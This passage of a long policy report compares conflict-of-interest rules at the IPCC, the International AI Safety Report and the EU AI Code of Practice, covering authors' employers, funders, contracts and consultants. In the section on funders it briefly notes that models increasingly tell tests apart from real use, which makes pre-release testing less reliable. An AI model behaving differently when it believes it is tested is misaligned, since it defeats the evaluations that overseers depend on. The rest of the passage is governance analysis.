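Paragraph 12 requires a direct and material gain, but the definition just before it covers any interest that could impair objectivity, whether or not the person gains anything. The guidance for the form joins the two with "and", which suggests that authors need to declare an interest only if it meets both tests. Yet the policy lists seats on the boards of advocacy groups among the interests that authors may have to declare, and few of these seats bring material gain. An expert whom an advocacy group pays may therefore have to declare the post, and the examiners may then conclude that it is not a conflict.

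Views and interests are treated differently for good reasons. People who have studied a subject for twenty years usually have opinions about it, and a panel without opinions would probably lack expertise too. IAP, a network of science academies, argues that a panel may need one strongly held view to balance another. Opinions are also easier to correct for, because an author's publications show what she thinks and her co-authors and reviewers can argue with her, but they cannot allow for a shareholding they do not know about. If officials could exclude people for their convictions, they could shape a report's conclusions by choosing whose convictions counted as bias.

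Opponents reply that paid advocacy is more than an opinion. Project Syndicate's *Green Bootleggers and Baptists* notes that both campaigners and renewable energy companies welcomed the 80 per cent claim. The title refers to the idea that preachers and alcohol smugglers both gained from bans on selling drink. An advocacy group may own no shares in the industry it favours but still depend on donors who expect it to defend a position.

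Balance is also hard to check. The form's only question about an author's opinions covers testimony in official proceedings, and the policy sets no limit on how many campaigners or company employees a team may include. *Renewables, the IPCC and Greenpeace* (2011), a post on a blog about a chapter of the IPCC's next report, accepted campaigners and company employees as authors as long as they were a minority and came from all walks of life. The policy also lacks the US academy's provision that someone totally committed to one view, and unwilling to consider contrary evidence, may be unfit to serve.

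The distinction works well for opinions that people are free to change. A university scientist who comes to doubt the 80 per cent scenario can publish her doubts and keep her job. Greenpeace's renewable energy director would find that much harder, because his salary depends on working for the cause. A researcher on a grant from an advocacy foundation falls between them, depending on how long the grant lasts and whether the foundation has ever renewed one after an unwelcome result. The IPCC's examiners can ask about this, but the policy does not explain how direct a gain has to be to count as a conflict.

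### What the committee has found

In March 2013, the committee reviewed 45 forms from Bureau members and their counterparts on greenhouse gas inventories. It found no conflicts, though it asked one person for more detail. It also found none in the 87 forms it received from candidates before the 2015 elections. According to IPCC (2026), it reviewed 46 annual updates in February 2026 and again found no conflicts. The working groups also identified no conflicts among authors in their reports for 2025.

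The IPCC's own review of the policy, IPCC (2016), gives reason to be careful with these results. Many candidates in 2015 had answered all three questions with only "No". The committee asked governments and then the candidates for more information, and in some cases it had to rely on their CVs. The review concluded that the committee had been judging conflicts on "very limited information", and the longer form followed later that year.

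WHO has reported conflicts in many of its guidelines. A lower number at the IPCC is to be expected, because WHO's disclosures cover a longer period and drug companies pay many medical experts. The IPCC's count of zero could mean that its leaders had no conflicts or that the forms did not reveal them. Outsiders cannot check because the forms are secret.

The committee spent much of its time on ties to governments. Some Bureau members also represented their countries in the UN climate negotiations, which draw on the IPCC's reports. The committee decided that one co-chair had no conflict but advised her not to negotiate on topics she handled for the IPCC. It also advised the secretariat to seat the IPCC's leaders apart from their national delegations when governments approved reports.

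### Authors from oil companies

In April 2017, according to ETC Group (2017), 108 campaign groups asked the IPCC to reconsider its choice of authors for a report on 1.5°C of warming, because two were senior employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco. The groups considered this a violation of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy. The US government had proposed the ExxonMobil author, according to Global Policy Forum's *Civil Society Letter to the IPCC Chair, Dr. Hoesung Lee* (2017).

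Greenpeace International was among the signatories. Six years earlier, Greenpeace had defended Teske's role partly by arguing that the IPCC drew on expertise from campaign groups, business and academia. The two positions are compatible if one accepts the policy's distinction, since an oil company can lose money because of a climate report and Greenpeace mostly cannot. But the policy does not bar people just for working at an oil company, and an employee's own gain from a chapter may be as indirect as a campaigner's.

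The dispute has returned in the current cycle. Mathiesen (2025), in *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body*, reported that critics had denounced a proposal to make a Saudi Aramco employee an author, calling it "political capture". The Daily Climate's *Saudi oil official’s role in climate science report raises conflict of interest* identifies him as Mustafa Babiker, an economist with 18 years at the company, proposed as a coordinating lead author of a chapter on reducing fossil fuel emissions. illuminem's *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report* reports that he got the post and that former US vice-president Al Gore warned of damage to the IPCC's credibility.

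Babiker's working group had to examine his form before he could start. The group's report for 2025 identified no conflicts, so if it examined the form that year, it did not class his job as one. The 2011 task group, by contrast, had presented the exception for unique contributions as a way for business representatives to keep taking part, with their conflicts made public. If the examiners find no conflict, they do not need the exception, and the IPCC does not have to publish its reasons.

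## The International AI Safety Report and its promise to be open about interests, 2023 to 2026

The British government commissioned the Safety Report from Bengio after the Bletchley Park summit. According to its press release of 1 February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, best practice at bodies such as the IPCC inspired the project's principles. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy was twelve years old by then. The British principles share the IPCC's aims of openness and balance, but they lack the forms, examiners and committee that the IPCC uses to pursue them.

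### One paragraph on interests

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures in 33 short paragraphs. Paragraph 7 requires the reports to be "transparent about the sources used and the interests of those contributing to outputs". No other paragraph deals with interests. The document does not define the word or set a look-back period or minimum amount. It also has no declaration form for contributors, no reviewer for what they declare, and no rule on recusal. Its procedures for disagreements about the text are more detailed. If the national advisers cannot reach consensus, the Chair decides, and an adviser who still disagrees can have the dissent recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

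Paragraph 7 is about the reports, so it most naturally means that interests should be disclosed publicly, in the reports themselves. That would go further than the IPCC, which keeps its disclosure forms secret. The paragraph is also broad in whom it covers. "Those contributing to outputs" must include the writers and could include the advisers and the companies that comment on drafts, whereas the IPCC exempts people who only supply material. But without a procedure, the writing team has to decide for itself what counts as an interest. A list of names and affiliations is enough if "interest" means an employer, but under WHO's definition it would leave out shares, grants, consulting fees and most past jobs.

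The Chair has the final say over the scope, the wording and the choice of writers. He also appoints the senior advisers, a group of prominent researchers who guide the writers. The secretariat, which sits in the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025), handles recruitment and advises him on it. Either could ask a candidate about shares and grants, and they may have done so, but the principles do not require them to ask or to keep a record. WHO's units also judge the experts they want to use, but they must work from a signed form and write down their reasons. The principles also do not specify who would examine the Chair's own interests. A minister appoints him, so the minister's department would be the most natural choice.

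Governments nominate the national advisers, and the Chair cannot choose among them. Japan's nominee in 2024 was Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. He represented Japan while Sony paid him, so WHO's exemption for government representatives would have covered his role for Japan but not his job at Sony. His employer was publicly known, however, and the advisers give technical feedback without deciding the text.

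Paragraph 14 calls for a review of the principles before any further reports. The organisational rules that follow it apply only to the interim and final versions of the first report, but paragraph 7 comes earlier and has no such limit. By October 2025, the UK government's web notice for the document, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), showed only one change since publication, a July 2025 update to the list of national advisers. It also announced the second edition. The government has since moved the Safety Report to a separate website, and the notice records no amendment to paragraph 7.

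### Names, employers and the word "independent"

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera et al., 2024), published in May 2024, listed an employer for each writer and senior adviser and included notes on two of the advisers. Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had contributed before taking up a role at Meta, and Paul Christiano before joining the US AI Safety Institute. These notes are useful because most rules miss the interest created by a job that someone is about to take. But they give only the order of events, not the dates, so a reader cannot tell whether Fung was already talking to Meta while she was advising on the text. IPCC authors have a duty to report changes promptly, which is meant for such cases.

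The first full edition followed in January 2025. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report 2025* presented it as the work of academics, developed in line with the principles, with "no industry or government influence over the content". Yet the government had commissioned the text and hosted its secretariat, and the same page thanks industry leaders for valuable comments, which the writers included where they saw the need. Comments that change the text are a form of influence, so the claim can only mean that neither companies nor governments could impose anything. That protects against outside pressure but does not address interests the writers themselves may have had, such as options on a lab's shares, which could influence them without any outside pressure.

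The front matter of the 2026 edition lists the contributors, with their roles and employers, and the reviewers. It includes a disclaimer that the text need not represent any contributor's views, but no statement of interests or account of who paid the writers.

These documents use "independent" in several senses, none of which means that a person has no financial interest in the subject. The word describes the writers' freedom to decide the text. It also appears in place of an employer for two of them, Girish Sastry and the lead writer, Stephen Clare. The executive summary applies it to more than 100 experts who gave guidance, some of whom governments had nominated. A press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report went further and described the 100 as the authors, although the report lists 33 writers.

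Even the one line that gives a contributor's employer depends on convention. The interim report listed Sören Mindermann, who led its scientific work, at Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. The November 2025 update listed him as independent, and three months later the 2026 edition listed him at Mila again, now as scientific adviser to the Chair. According to a footnote, he held that post from February to July 2025 and was a consultant afterwards. Both labels may have been accurate at the time, but they would give readers quite different ideas of how close he was to the Chair.

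### Where the writers and advisers work

The table groups the contributors to the 2026 edition by the employer printed beside each name. "Writers" covers the two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other members of the writing group. The count excludes the Chair, his two special advisers, the secretariat and the national advisers.

| Listed employer | Writers | Senior advisers |
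|---|---|---|
| University | 14 | 17 |
| Research institute or public research programme | 4 | 4 |
| Organisation specialising in AI risk or AI policy | 10 | 1 |
| General think tank or professional body | 2 | 2 |
| Government agency | 1 | 0 |
| No employer ("Independent") | 2 | 0 |
| Lab | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 24 |

Some of these placements are matters of judgement. Mila, the French institute Inria, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen and the Alan Turing Institute in London count as research institutes, though all work closely with universities. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience studies extreme risks besides AI, and Telic Research is small and little known, but both fit the third row better than any other. Moving them would reduce that row from ten writers to eight.

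No writer or senior adviser is listed as employed by a lab, whereas the UN Panel includes lab employees.

The contributor list gives only present employers, so it leaves out past work for AI labs. Sastry co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser whose entry reads "University of Toronto", worked for Google until 2023. Both facts are well known in the field, and neither is evidence of a remaining stake. But a minister's assistant could not learn from the contributor page that either man had worked for a lab, or whether he had kept any shares. WHO's form covers past employment and shareholdings.

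Nearly a third of the writers come from organisations that specialise in AI risk or policy, including one of the three chapter leads, Malcolm Murray of the French nonprofit SaferAI. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated might object that these writers were bound to find them serious. Under the IPCC's distinction, this objection is about views, and the remedy is to balance them. The Chair did recruit dissenters, including Sayash Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser. Both are at Princeton and are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive slowly. The principles also require a breadth of views, but they are much vaguer about money.

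### From employers to funders

Epoch AI studies trends in computing power and AI capabilities, the Centre for the Governance of AI works on policy, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Each of these three specialist organisations employs one of the 33 writers. All three appear in the public list of grants made by Coefficient Giving, whose main donor owns a stake in Anthropic. The contributor page lists each writer's employer, but not the grants or the donor's stake.

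All of this is public, and a reader who knows the field could trace it in an afternoon. But the reader could not find out whether a Coefficient grant paid for that writer's time, how much of the employer's budget it covered, or whether the writer knew about the donor's shares. A declaration of interests is the usual way to get these answers, because the writer fills it in and is best placed to know.

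Such a tie could influence the text in either direction. The 2026 edition reports that testing models before release has become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This could help an organisation like Apollo by showing that better tests are needed, or hurt it by casting doubt on the tests it already runs. The finding rests on published research and went through several rounds of review, so there is no particular reason to doubt it. Public disclosure of such ties would let readers take them into account when judging the passage.

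### Companies and other reviewers

The acknowledgements list the 18 companies under "Industry", including Anthropic, OpenAI, the consultancy Deloitte and small firms such as Digital Umuganda, but don't name the employees who read the draft. This is probably enough for a reviewer who speaks for a company, since the company's interest is obvious and the writers can discount its comments accordingly.

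The label "Civil society" is less helpful. It covers thirty organisations, including NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Five others also employ people who helped write the report: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. Specialist organisations have an obvious reason to comment, and the comments may have come from staff who had no part in the drafting, but those staff would still have been reviewing their colleagues' work.

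A third list has 71 informal reviewers, with no affiliations. It includes James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Readers who don't recognise the names cannot tell which reviewers work for a lab, used to work for one, or run a nonprofit that a lab's investors support. Adding employers would have taken about two more pages, and it is the easiest improvement the team could make.

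The writers decide which comments to accept, and the Chair can overrule them, so the writers' and the Chair's interests matter most for the final text.

### The contract with Mila

Bengio's interests are better documented than anyone else's, partly because the British government has to publish notices of what it buys. In August 2024 it gave Mila a £200,000 contract for the first report and its interim version, which had come out three months earlier. The purchasing office of two ministries, DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, recorded a single tender in its notice, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and wrote that only Mila could supply the service, "owing to technical reasons".

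The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave Mila a larger contract for the 2026 edition. It announced in a notice of 23 April, *International Resource* (2025), that it would pay Mila £720,000, again without a competition. Mila was to find, employ and pay the specialists who wrote the report, along with designers, proofreaders and copyeditors. DSIT confirmed the award on 19 May, with the contract due to end on 31 March 2026.

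The department's main reason was its "unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". It argued that the writers had to answer to him and that hiring them through his institute, Mila, created a direct link. It also praised Mila's concentration of AI researchers and its record on the first report. The argument is practical, and a rival supplier would have had trouble matching Mila on these points. It is also partly circular. A minister chose Bengio as Chair, his institute received the contract because he was Chair, and the contract then paid for a team he selected.

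Mila's gain was probably modest, since much of the money must have gone on wages and fees. The contract matters more because it created a funding tie for the writers it covered. They were paid, through the Chair's institute, by a government whose own AI Security Institute works on the subjects they were assessing. The printed affiliations do not reveal this tie, because they list a writer from Oxford or Stanford only as a member of that university. The 2026 edition names Mila as part of the secretariat, but its front matter does not mention that Mila was paying people to write.

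The April notice contains the line "Conflicts assessment prepared/revised: Yes". *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), an essay on Bengio's various roles, says the Procurement Act 2023 requires such an assessment. Kahl reports that a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment, or at least a summary. The minister replied that the Act requires the government only to confirm that an assessment exists, which it had already done.

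Someone in the department therefore considered conflicts of interest in this purchase. The public does not know which interests that person looked at, or whether the department took any steps as a result. Because this kind of assessment concerns the purchase, it may not have covered whether Bengio's other posts could affect what the report said.

### The Alignment Project and the grant to LawZero

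Two of those other posts involve the AI Security Institute, which also provides the Safety Report's secretariat. The institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It lists the fund's backers, who include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, several philanthropies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In July 2025 Bengio joined the fund's advisory board, whose members are supposed to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project.

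In June 2025, a month before he joined the board, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build a safe kind of AI system it calls Scientist AI. LawZero applied to the Alignment Project and won a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads, according to Kahl, who cites a second Lords answer from October 2026. If the fund had divided £27 million equally among the 60 projects it chose, each would have received about £450,000. The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally, although he leads the project.

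The AI Security Institute says it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101 of them, and that expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals. The minister told the Lords that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". If so, Bengio had no vote on his own grant, which removes the most obvious concern.

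A smaller remaining worry is that a person who helps to set a fund's priorities can make some applications more likely to succeed without ever seeing them. Kahl points out that the institute published the first call for proposals on the same day that it announced the board. The members could have shaped that call only if the institute had consulted them beforehand, and the answer did not make clear whether it had. The peer had also asked what interests the board's members declared and what recusal arrangements applied in the first round. Kahl reports that the answer did not address either point. Declarations and recusals may exist, but the government has not told Parliament about them.

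The British government has been more open in another case. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder that backs the Alignment Project and employs one of the Safety Report's writers. In the summer of 2026 he accepted a job at Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, explained in a letter to a House of Commons committee how officials had assessed the conflict and what they had agreed with Clifford. He was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and ensure that what he learned at ARIA was not used to the company's advantage. Clifford resigned in September but stayed until November, and during that time ARIA had to report to the minister's department every fortnight on how it was applying the rules.

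McDonald's letter shows that the government can tell the public how it manages an interest without publishing anyone's declaration form. The government could have described the arrangements for the Alignment Project's advisers in a paragraph or two. Clifford's conflict was, however, plainer than any of Bengio's, because he was joining a company that could profit from ARIA's decisions. A code of conduct for the boards of public bodies also covered him, whereas the Safety Report has no board. And McDonald was answering pointed questions from the committee's chair.

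### What LawZero adds to the Chair's interests

The October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), disclosed Bengio's role at LawZero by listing it beside his name, along with Mila and the Université de Montréal. The 2026 edition did the same. The Alignment Project's page on its advisers lists only his posts at the university and Mila. But the AI Security Institute described LawZero as his foundation when it announced the grant, so it was not hiding the connection.

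The affiliation does not reveal who funds LawZero. At its launch, LawZero published its donors' names: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Open Philanthropy, which is now Coefficient. Tallinn and Coefficient's main donor both own shares in Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences also supports the Alignment Project, a fund that supports LawZero. A reader of the Safety Report would have to know to look elsewhere for this information.

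LawZero's need for income could in principle influence the text. The 2026 edition has sections on losing control of AI systems and on technical safeguards, and Scientist AI is meant to help with both. If the report makes governments more worried about loss of control, they may spend more on research of this kind, and LawZero could receive some of the money. Bengio had been warning of such dangers for two years before he founded LawZero, and his opinion is not a conflict of interest. However, the organisation's need for grants is an interest, even if it favours the same conclusions and he makes no personal profit from it.

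The Safety Report is neutral on policy and has many other writers, which limits the effect of the Chair's interests. But the Chair makes the final decisions, and paragraph 7 doesn't provide for anyone to ask him about those interests. The IPCC's rules require someone to examine such interests before the work begins.

Bengio also chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which helps fund the Alignment Project, so he has advised a funder, advised the fund and led a project that the fund pays for. He also helped to draft the EU Code and co-chairs the UN Panel. Kahl accepts that each appointment makes sense and presents his questions as questions for the institutions, not as allegations against Bengio. He objects that a purchasing office looks at a purchase and a grant panel at applications, but no institution has shown that it considered how the roles affect one another.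 He wants each body to ask about outside posts relevant to the job it is giving, rather than have a global supervisor of experts. The first question on the IPCC's form already does roughly this.

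## The EU Code asks its chairs to have no interest, 2024 to 2026

The European Commission set stricter terms for the EU Code's drafters than the British government had set for the Safety Report's writers. The Commission made independence a condition of appointment and asked applicants to declare their interests. These terms appear in the European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest*, which opened on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force.

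In the call, the AI Office described the main task of the chairs and vice-chairs as synthesising what other participants submitted. The thirteen people it appointed had more power than that. They wrote three drafts and the final text, and because nobody voted, they could keep a rule that most participants opposed. Twenty-six companies later signed the EU Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

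### What the chairs had to declare

Only four sentences of the call deal with the chairs' interests. The first requires a chair to have "no financial interest or other interest, which could affect their independence" or make them less impartial or objective. The AI Office probably meant to rule out only interests that could affect a chair's independence, although the comma before "which", read strictly, rules out anyone with any interest at all. Applicants also had to declare "any direct or indirect interests", which would have little point if any interest disqualified them.

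Even on this milder reading, the test is stricter on paper than those of WHO and the IPCC. WHO can keep an expert with a minor interest and publish the interest, and the IPCC can make an exception for an author whose contribution is unique. The AI Office's call mentions no such exception and no partial remedy, such as recusal from one topic. A candidate with €2,000 of Microsoft shares would therefore either pass or fail, which gives an official who badly wants that candidate a reason to decide that €2,000 is too little to influence anyone.

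The call is also slightly unclear about how much weight independence carries. The sentence on independence uses "must", but it appears in a list of criteria that the AI Office would consider, alongside expertise and the ability to do the job. The office did not mention perceived conflicts of interest, so it is uncertain whether one would have counted against a candidate.

Applicants had to work out what an "indirect" interest was. As with WHO's form, two candidates funded by the same foundation could answer differently, one listing the foundation's shares in a lab and the other listing only an employer. The IPCC, in its guidance, at least tells authors to consider their funders' interests. The interests also had to be "related to the Code of Practice drawing-up", which could mean an interest in what the EU Code requires or, more narrowly, an interest in the drafting process, such as a contract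 to advise a participant.

The call has no look-back period and refers to interests that applicants "may have", in the present tense. Someone who had left a lab the month before and kept no shares could reasonably have declared nothing. Applicants had to send a CV, so the AI Office would still have learned about the job, but CVs often leave out consultancies and seldom list grants to an employer. The separate online application form may have included more precise questions.

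Applicants declared their interests when they applied, by 25 August 2024, and the call did not require them to report later changes. The AI Office expected the work to end in April 2025, but the chairs did not finish until July. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, launched his nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, about a month before the EU Code came out. Two of its first funders have links to Anthropic shares, and Anthropic signed the EU Code. The launch was public, so the AI Office almost certainly knew about it and may have discussed it with him. The IPCC's rules would have required him to report it.

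The AI Office selected and appointed the chairs itself. The call does not mention an ethics officer, an outside reviewer or a duty to record the reasons for a decision. The office had only 36 days between the application deadline and the opening meeting to choose thirteen people and check whether hundreds of organisations and individuals were eligible to take part.

The chairs signed a separate declaration of confidentiality, which forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. The declaration could prevent a chair from telling the public that a colleague had left the room during a discussion. WHO's review committee had considered such secrecy a reason to be more open about appointments.

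### Unpaid work

The chairs were unpaid, so they had no fee to lose by displeasing the Commission. But they were expected to work on the EU Code every week, with intensive periods around each draft, and somebody had to cover their living costs. A tenured professor could rely on a university salary. The head of a small nonprofit needed donors willing to pay for the time, and a doctoral student needed a stipend or a supervisor who accepted time away from research.

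An employer's funding therefore matters more when the work is unpaid, and the AI Office did not ask about it directly. The British government's contract with Mila for the Safety Report is recorded in a public procurement notice, but no similar document shows who paid for a vice-chair's work on the EU Code.

### The thousand other participants

Nearly 1,000 members of the Plenary, the assembly that commented on drafts, attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. None of them had to declare interests. To join, trade associations, civil society organisations and companies that build products on other companies' models had to demonstrate a "legitimate interest" in the EU Code, and model providers had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to.

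These lighter terms mostly make sense, since the interest of a company like Google in rules on its own models is obvious. Organisations also had to join the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of groups that try to influence EU policy, in which nonprofits name their main sources of funding. But the chairs applied as individuals, so a nonprofit whose director helped write the EU Code could stay off the register, even though one that only commented on it had to disclose its main funders.

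Academics and other independent experts in the Plenary took part as individuals and had to prove only that they had relevant expertise. A professor who advised an AI lab two days a week could therefore comment as an academic without being asked about the lab, whereas WHO would ask the same professor for a declaration of interests.

Participants did not always know who the others were. The AI Office wrote in the call that it "might" publish their names. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that the secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not receive it. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards.

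Model providers also attended separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office had promised to share minutes with every participant, but the investigation's sources said it had not done so. Outsiders therefore could not see which interests the chairs had declared or what the companies with the most at stake had told them.

### Who the AI Office appointed

The AI Office introduced the chairs on 30 September 2024 with short biographies, which IEU Monitoring (2024) republished. The table lists each person's position and the other roles most relevant here.

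| Group and role | Name | Position in September 2024 | Other roles in the biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, co-chair | Nuria Oliver | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Adviser to the Safety Report; board member of Spain's AI supervisory agency |
| Copyright, co-chair | Alexander Peukert | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt | Former chair of the European Copyright Society |
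| Transparency, vice-chair | Rishi Bommasani | Researcher, Stanford University | None |
| Copyright, vice-chair | Céline Castets-Renard | Law professor, University of Ottawa | None |
| Risk assessment, chair | Matthias Samwald | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | None |
| Risk assessment, vice-chair | Marta Ziosi | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Oxford | Founder of the nonprofit AI for People |
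| Risk assessment, vice-chair | Alexander Zacherl | Independent systems designer | Formerly at DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute |
| Risk mitigation, chair | Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila | Posts at two other Canadian research bodies |
| Risk mitigation, vice-chair | Daniel Privitera | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin | Lead writer of the Safety Report |
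| Risk mitigation, vice-chair | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral student, University of Cambridge | Formerly an adviser to a British minister, a researcher at Mila and an engineer at start-ups |
| Company governance, chair | Marietje Schaake | Fellow, Stanford University | Member of the UN Advisory Body; former member of the European Parliament |
| Company governance, vice-chair | Markus Anderljung | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | Formerly at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the UK Cabinet Office and the consultancy EY |
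| Company governance, vice-chair | Anka Reuel | Doctoral student, Stanford University | Fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center |

Nine of the thirteen worked or studied mainly at universities, and none was employed by a lab. Only Zacherl's biography lists a lab among past employers. He worked on simulated environments for AI research at Google's DeepMind, then helped build technical teams at the British institute. The biography does not give the dates of the DeepMind job or indicate whether he kept any shares in Google's parent company. He may have kept none, or he may have declared some and satisfied the AI Office that they were too small to matter.

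Other entries are too general to show whether the person had a tie. Oliver's 25 years of research included time in "industry", and Rajkumar had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco, but their biographies name no companies. Schaake sat on the boards of several nonprofits, also unnamed. The IPCC's form requires authors to list such seats. These omissions are normal, because institutions write short biographies to introduce people rather than to help readers look for conflicts.

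None of the biographies mentions a funder. The clearest lead to one is Anderljung's earlier job at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has received grants from Coefficient Giving. His entry gives no full-time employer for 2024, so the entry does not show whether this funding tie was current. For the others, a reader would have to trace the funding of each university programme or nonprofit, and still could not find out whether a particular grant had paid for the chair's time.

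Oliver, Privitera, Schaake and Bengio had also worked on other texts covered here. Both of Bengio's vice-chairs had connections to him, Privitera through the Safety Report and Rajkumar through Mila. Such connections are common in a small field and are not financial interests, but they make it awkward for colleagues to question one another's interests, which is one reason to have an outside reviewer.

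### Whether the public saw the declarations

According to the call, the declarations and CVs of the appointed chairs "might be made publicly available". This warned applicants that the AI Office could publish the documents, but did not commit it to doing so. The warning did not apply to rejected applicants.

The AI Office published the chairs' biographies. As of its 29 March 2025 version, the European Commission's web page on the drafting, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, linked to the biographies and all three drafts, but not to any declarations. It is unclear from these pages whether the office published the declarations elsewhere or released them on request. EU residents have a right to request documents from the Commission, which may withhold them to protect personal data. A chair would have had some difficulty objecting to release on those grounds, because the terms of application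 mentioned publication.

The chairs may have declared interests, and the AI Office may have read the forms carefully and turned down candidates because of what they declared. But the office had more information than the public did, and readers of the EU Code could rely only on the office's description of the chairs as independent experts.

### The consultants who helped with the drafting

The AI Office also hired contractors to support the chairs. In the call, it described their work as logistical and administrative, such as "consolidating inputs". The contract went to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, which led it, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors managed relations with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised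 written comments that went into the drafting.

Summarising the submissions gave the contractors some influence. Almost 430 submissions arrived before the first draft, and unpaid chairs with other jobs could not study all of them closely, so the contractors could decide which objections the chairs saw first. Nobody has shown that the contractors slanted a summary, and the chairs presumably still had access to the original comments.

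The investigation found that all three had ties to companies whose models the EU Code covers:

- Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when the drafting was under way. Wavestone also worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses.
- Accenture, which had bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
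- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year before tax.

According to an earlier press report, Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. This may have been literally true, because the clients in the Copilot work were French companies and Microsoft was the partner. The distinction matters little if Wavestone's income depends on companies buying Copilot. The five memberships at CEPS would bring in at most €150,000 a year, which is modest for a think tank but far more than WHO's threshold for an individual.

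Corporate Europe Observatory argued that such firms could hardly be expected to give advice that would hurt their own clients. But Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and a stricter EU Code could bring it more of that work. It may therefore have had reasons to want both a lenient Code and a strict one, which makes bias harder to predict but does not remove the conflict.

Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission should reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its capacity to work impartially. In its request for bids, the Commission asked whether the contractors had a conflict of interest. Their answers are not in the published investigation. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the investigators that ties are not automatically a conflict and that the Commission has wide discretion.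 He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked them independently.

The investigators asked the right questions, but the Commission had not replied when the investigation was published. Wavestone refused to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two organisations did not respond. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported in early June that the two campaign groups said the Commission had still not answered their follow-up questions.

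### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 4 June 2025 the groups planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups accused Wavestone and Intellera of having a direct commercial interest in the rules. The tender required the firms involved to have no conflicting interests that might harm their performance of the contract, so the groups argued that the Commission should have rejected the bid. Kroet also reported that the Commission denied the groups' separate claim that technology companies had better access to the drafting, but this denial does not address the consultants.

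The groups had a precedent in the case of BlackRock, an asset manager that won a contract in 2020 to study how banking supervisors should treat environmental risks, a subject that affected its own investments. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reports that the previous Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found the Commission's checks on BlackRock's conflicts insufficient. The EU then changed its procurement law to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. In another case, the Commission ended a consultancy's contract in August 2023, after the Ombudsman had opened an inquiry, because it thought the resulting study might be perceived as biased. If the Commission had applied that standard to the EU Code, Wavestone's partnership with Microsoft would have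 needed at least a public explanation.

The complaint does not appear to have led to a finding. In 2026 Anjinho named three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none was about the contractors. She may have declined to open an inquiry or closed one earlier.

One of the three concerned possible gaps between the AI Act and the EU Code, including on reporting energy use. Anjinho closed it on 8 October, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Another followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory about the private bodies that write technical standards for the AI Act. It ended with a request that the Commission make the development of those standards more transparent,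 according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Both outcomes concern related problems, and neither is a ruling on the consultants.

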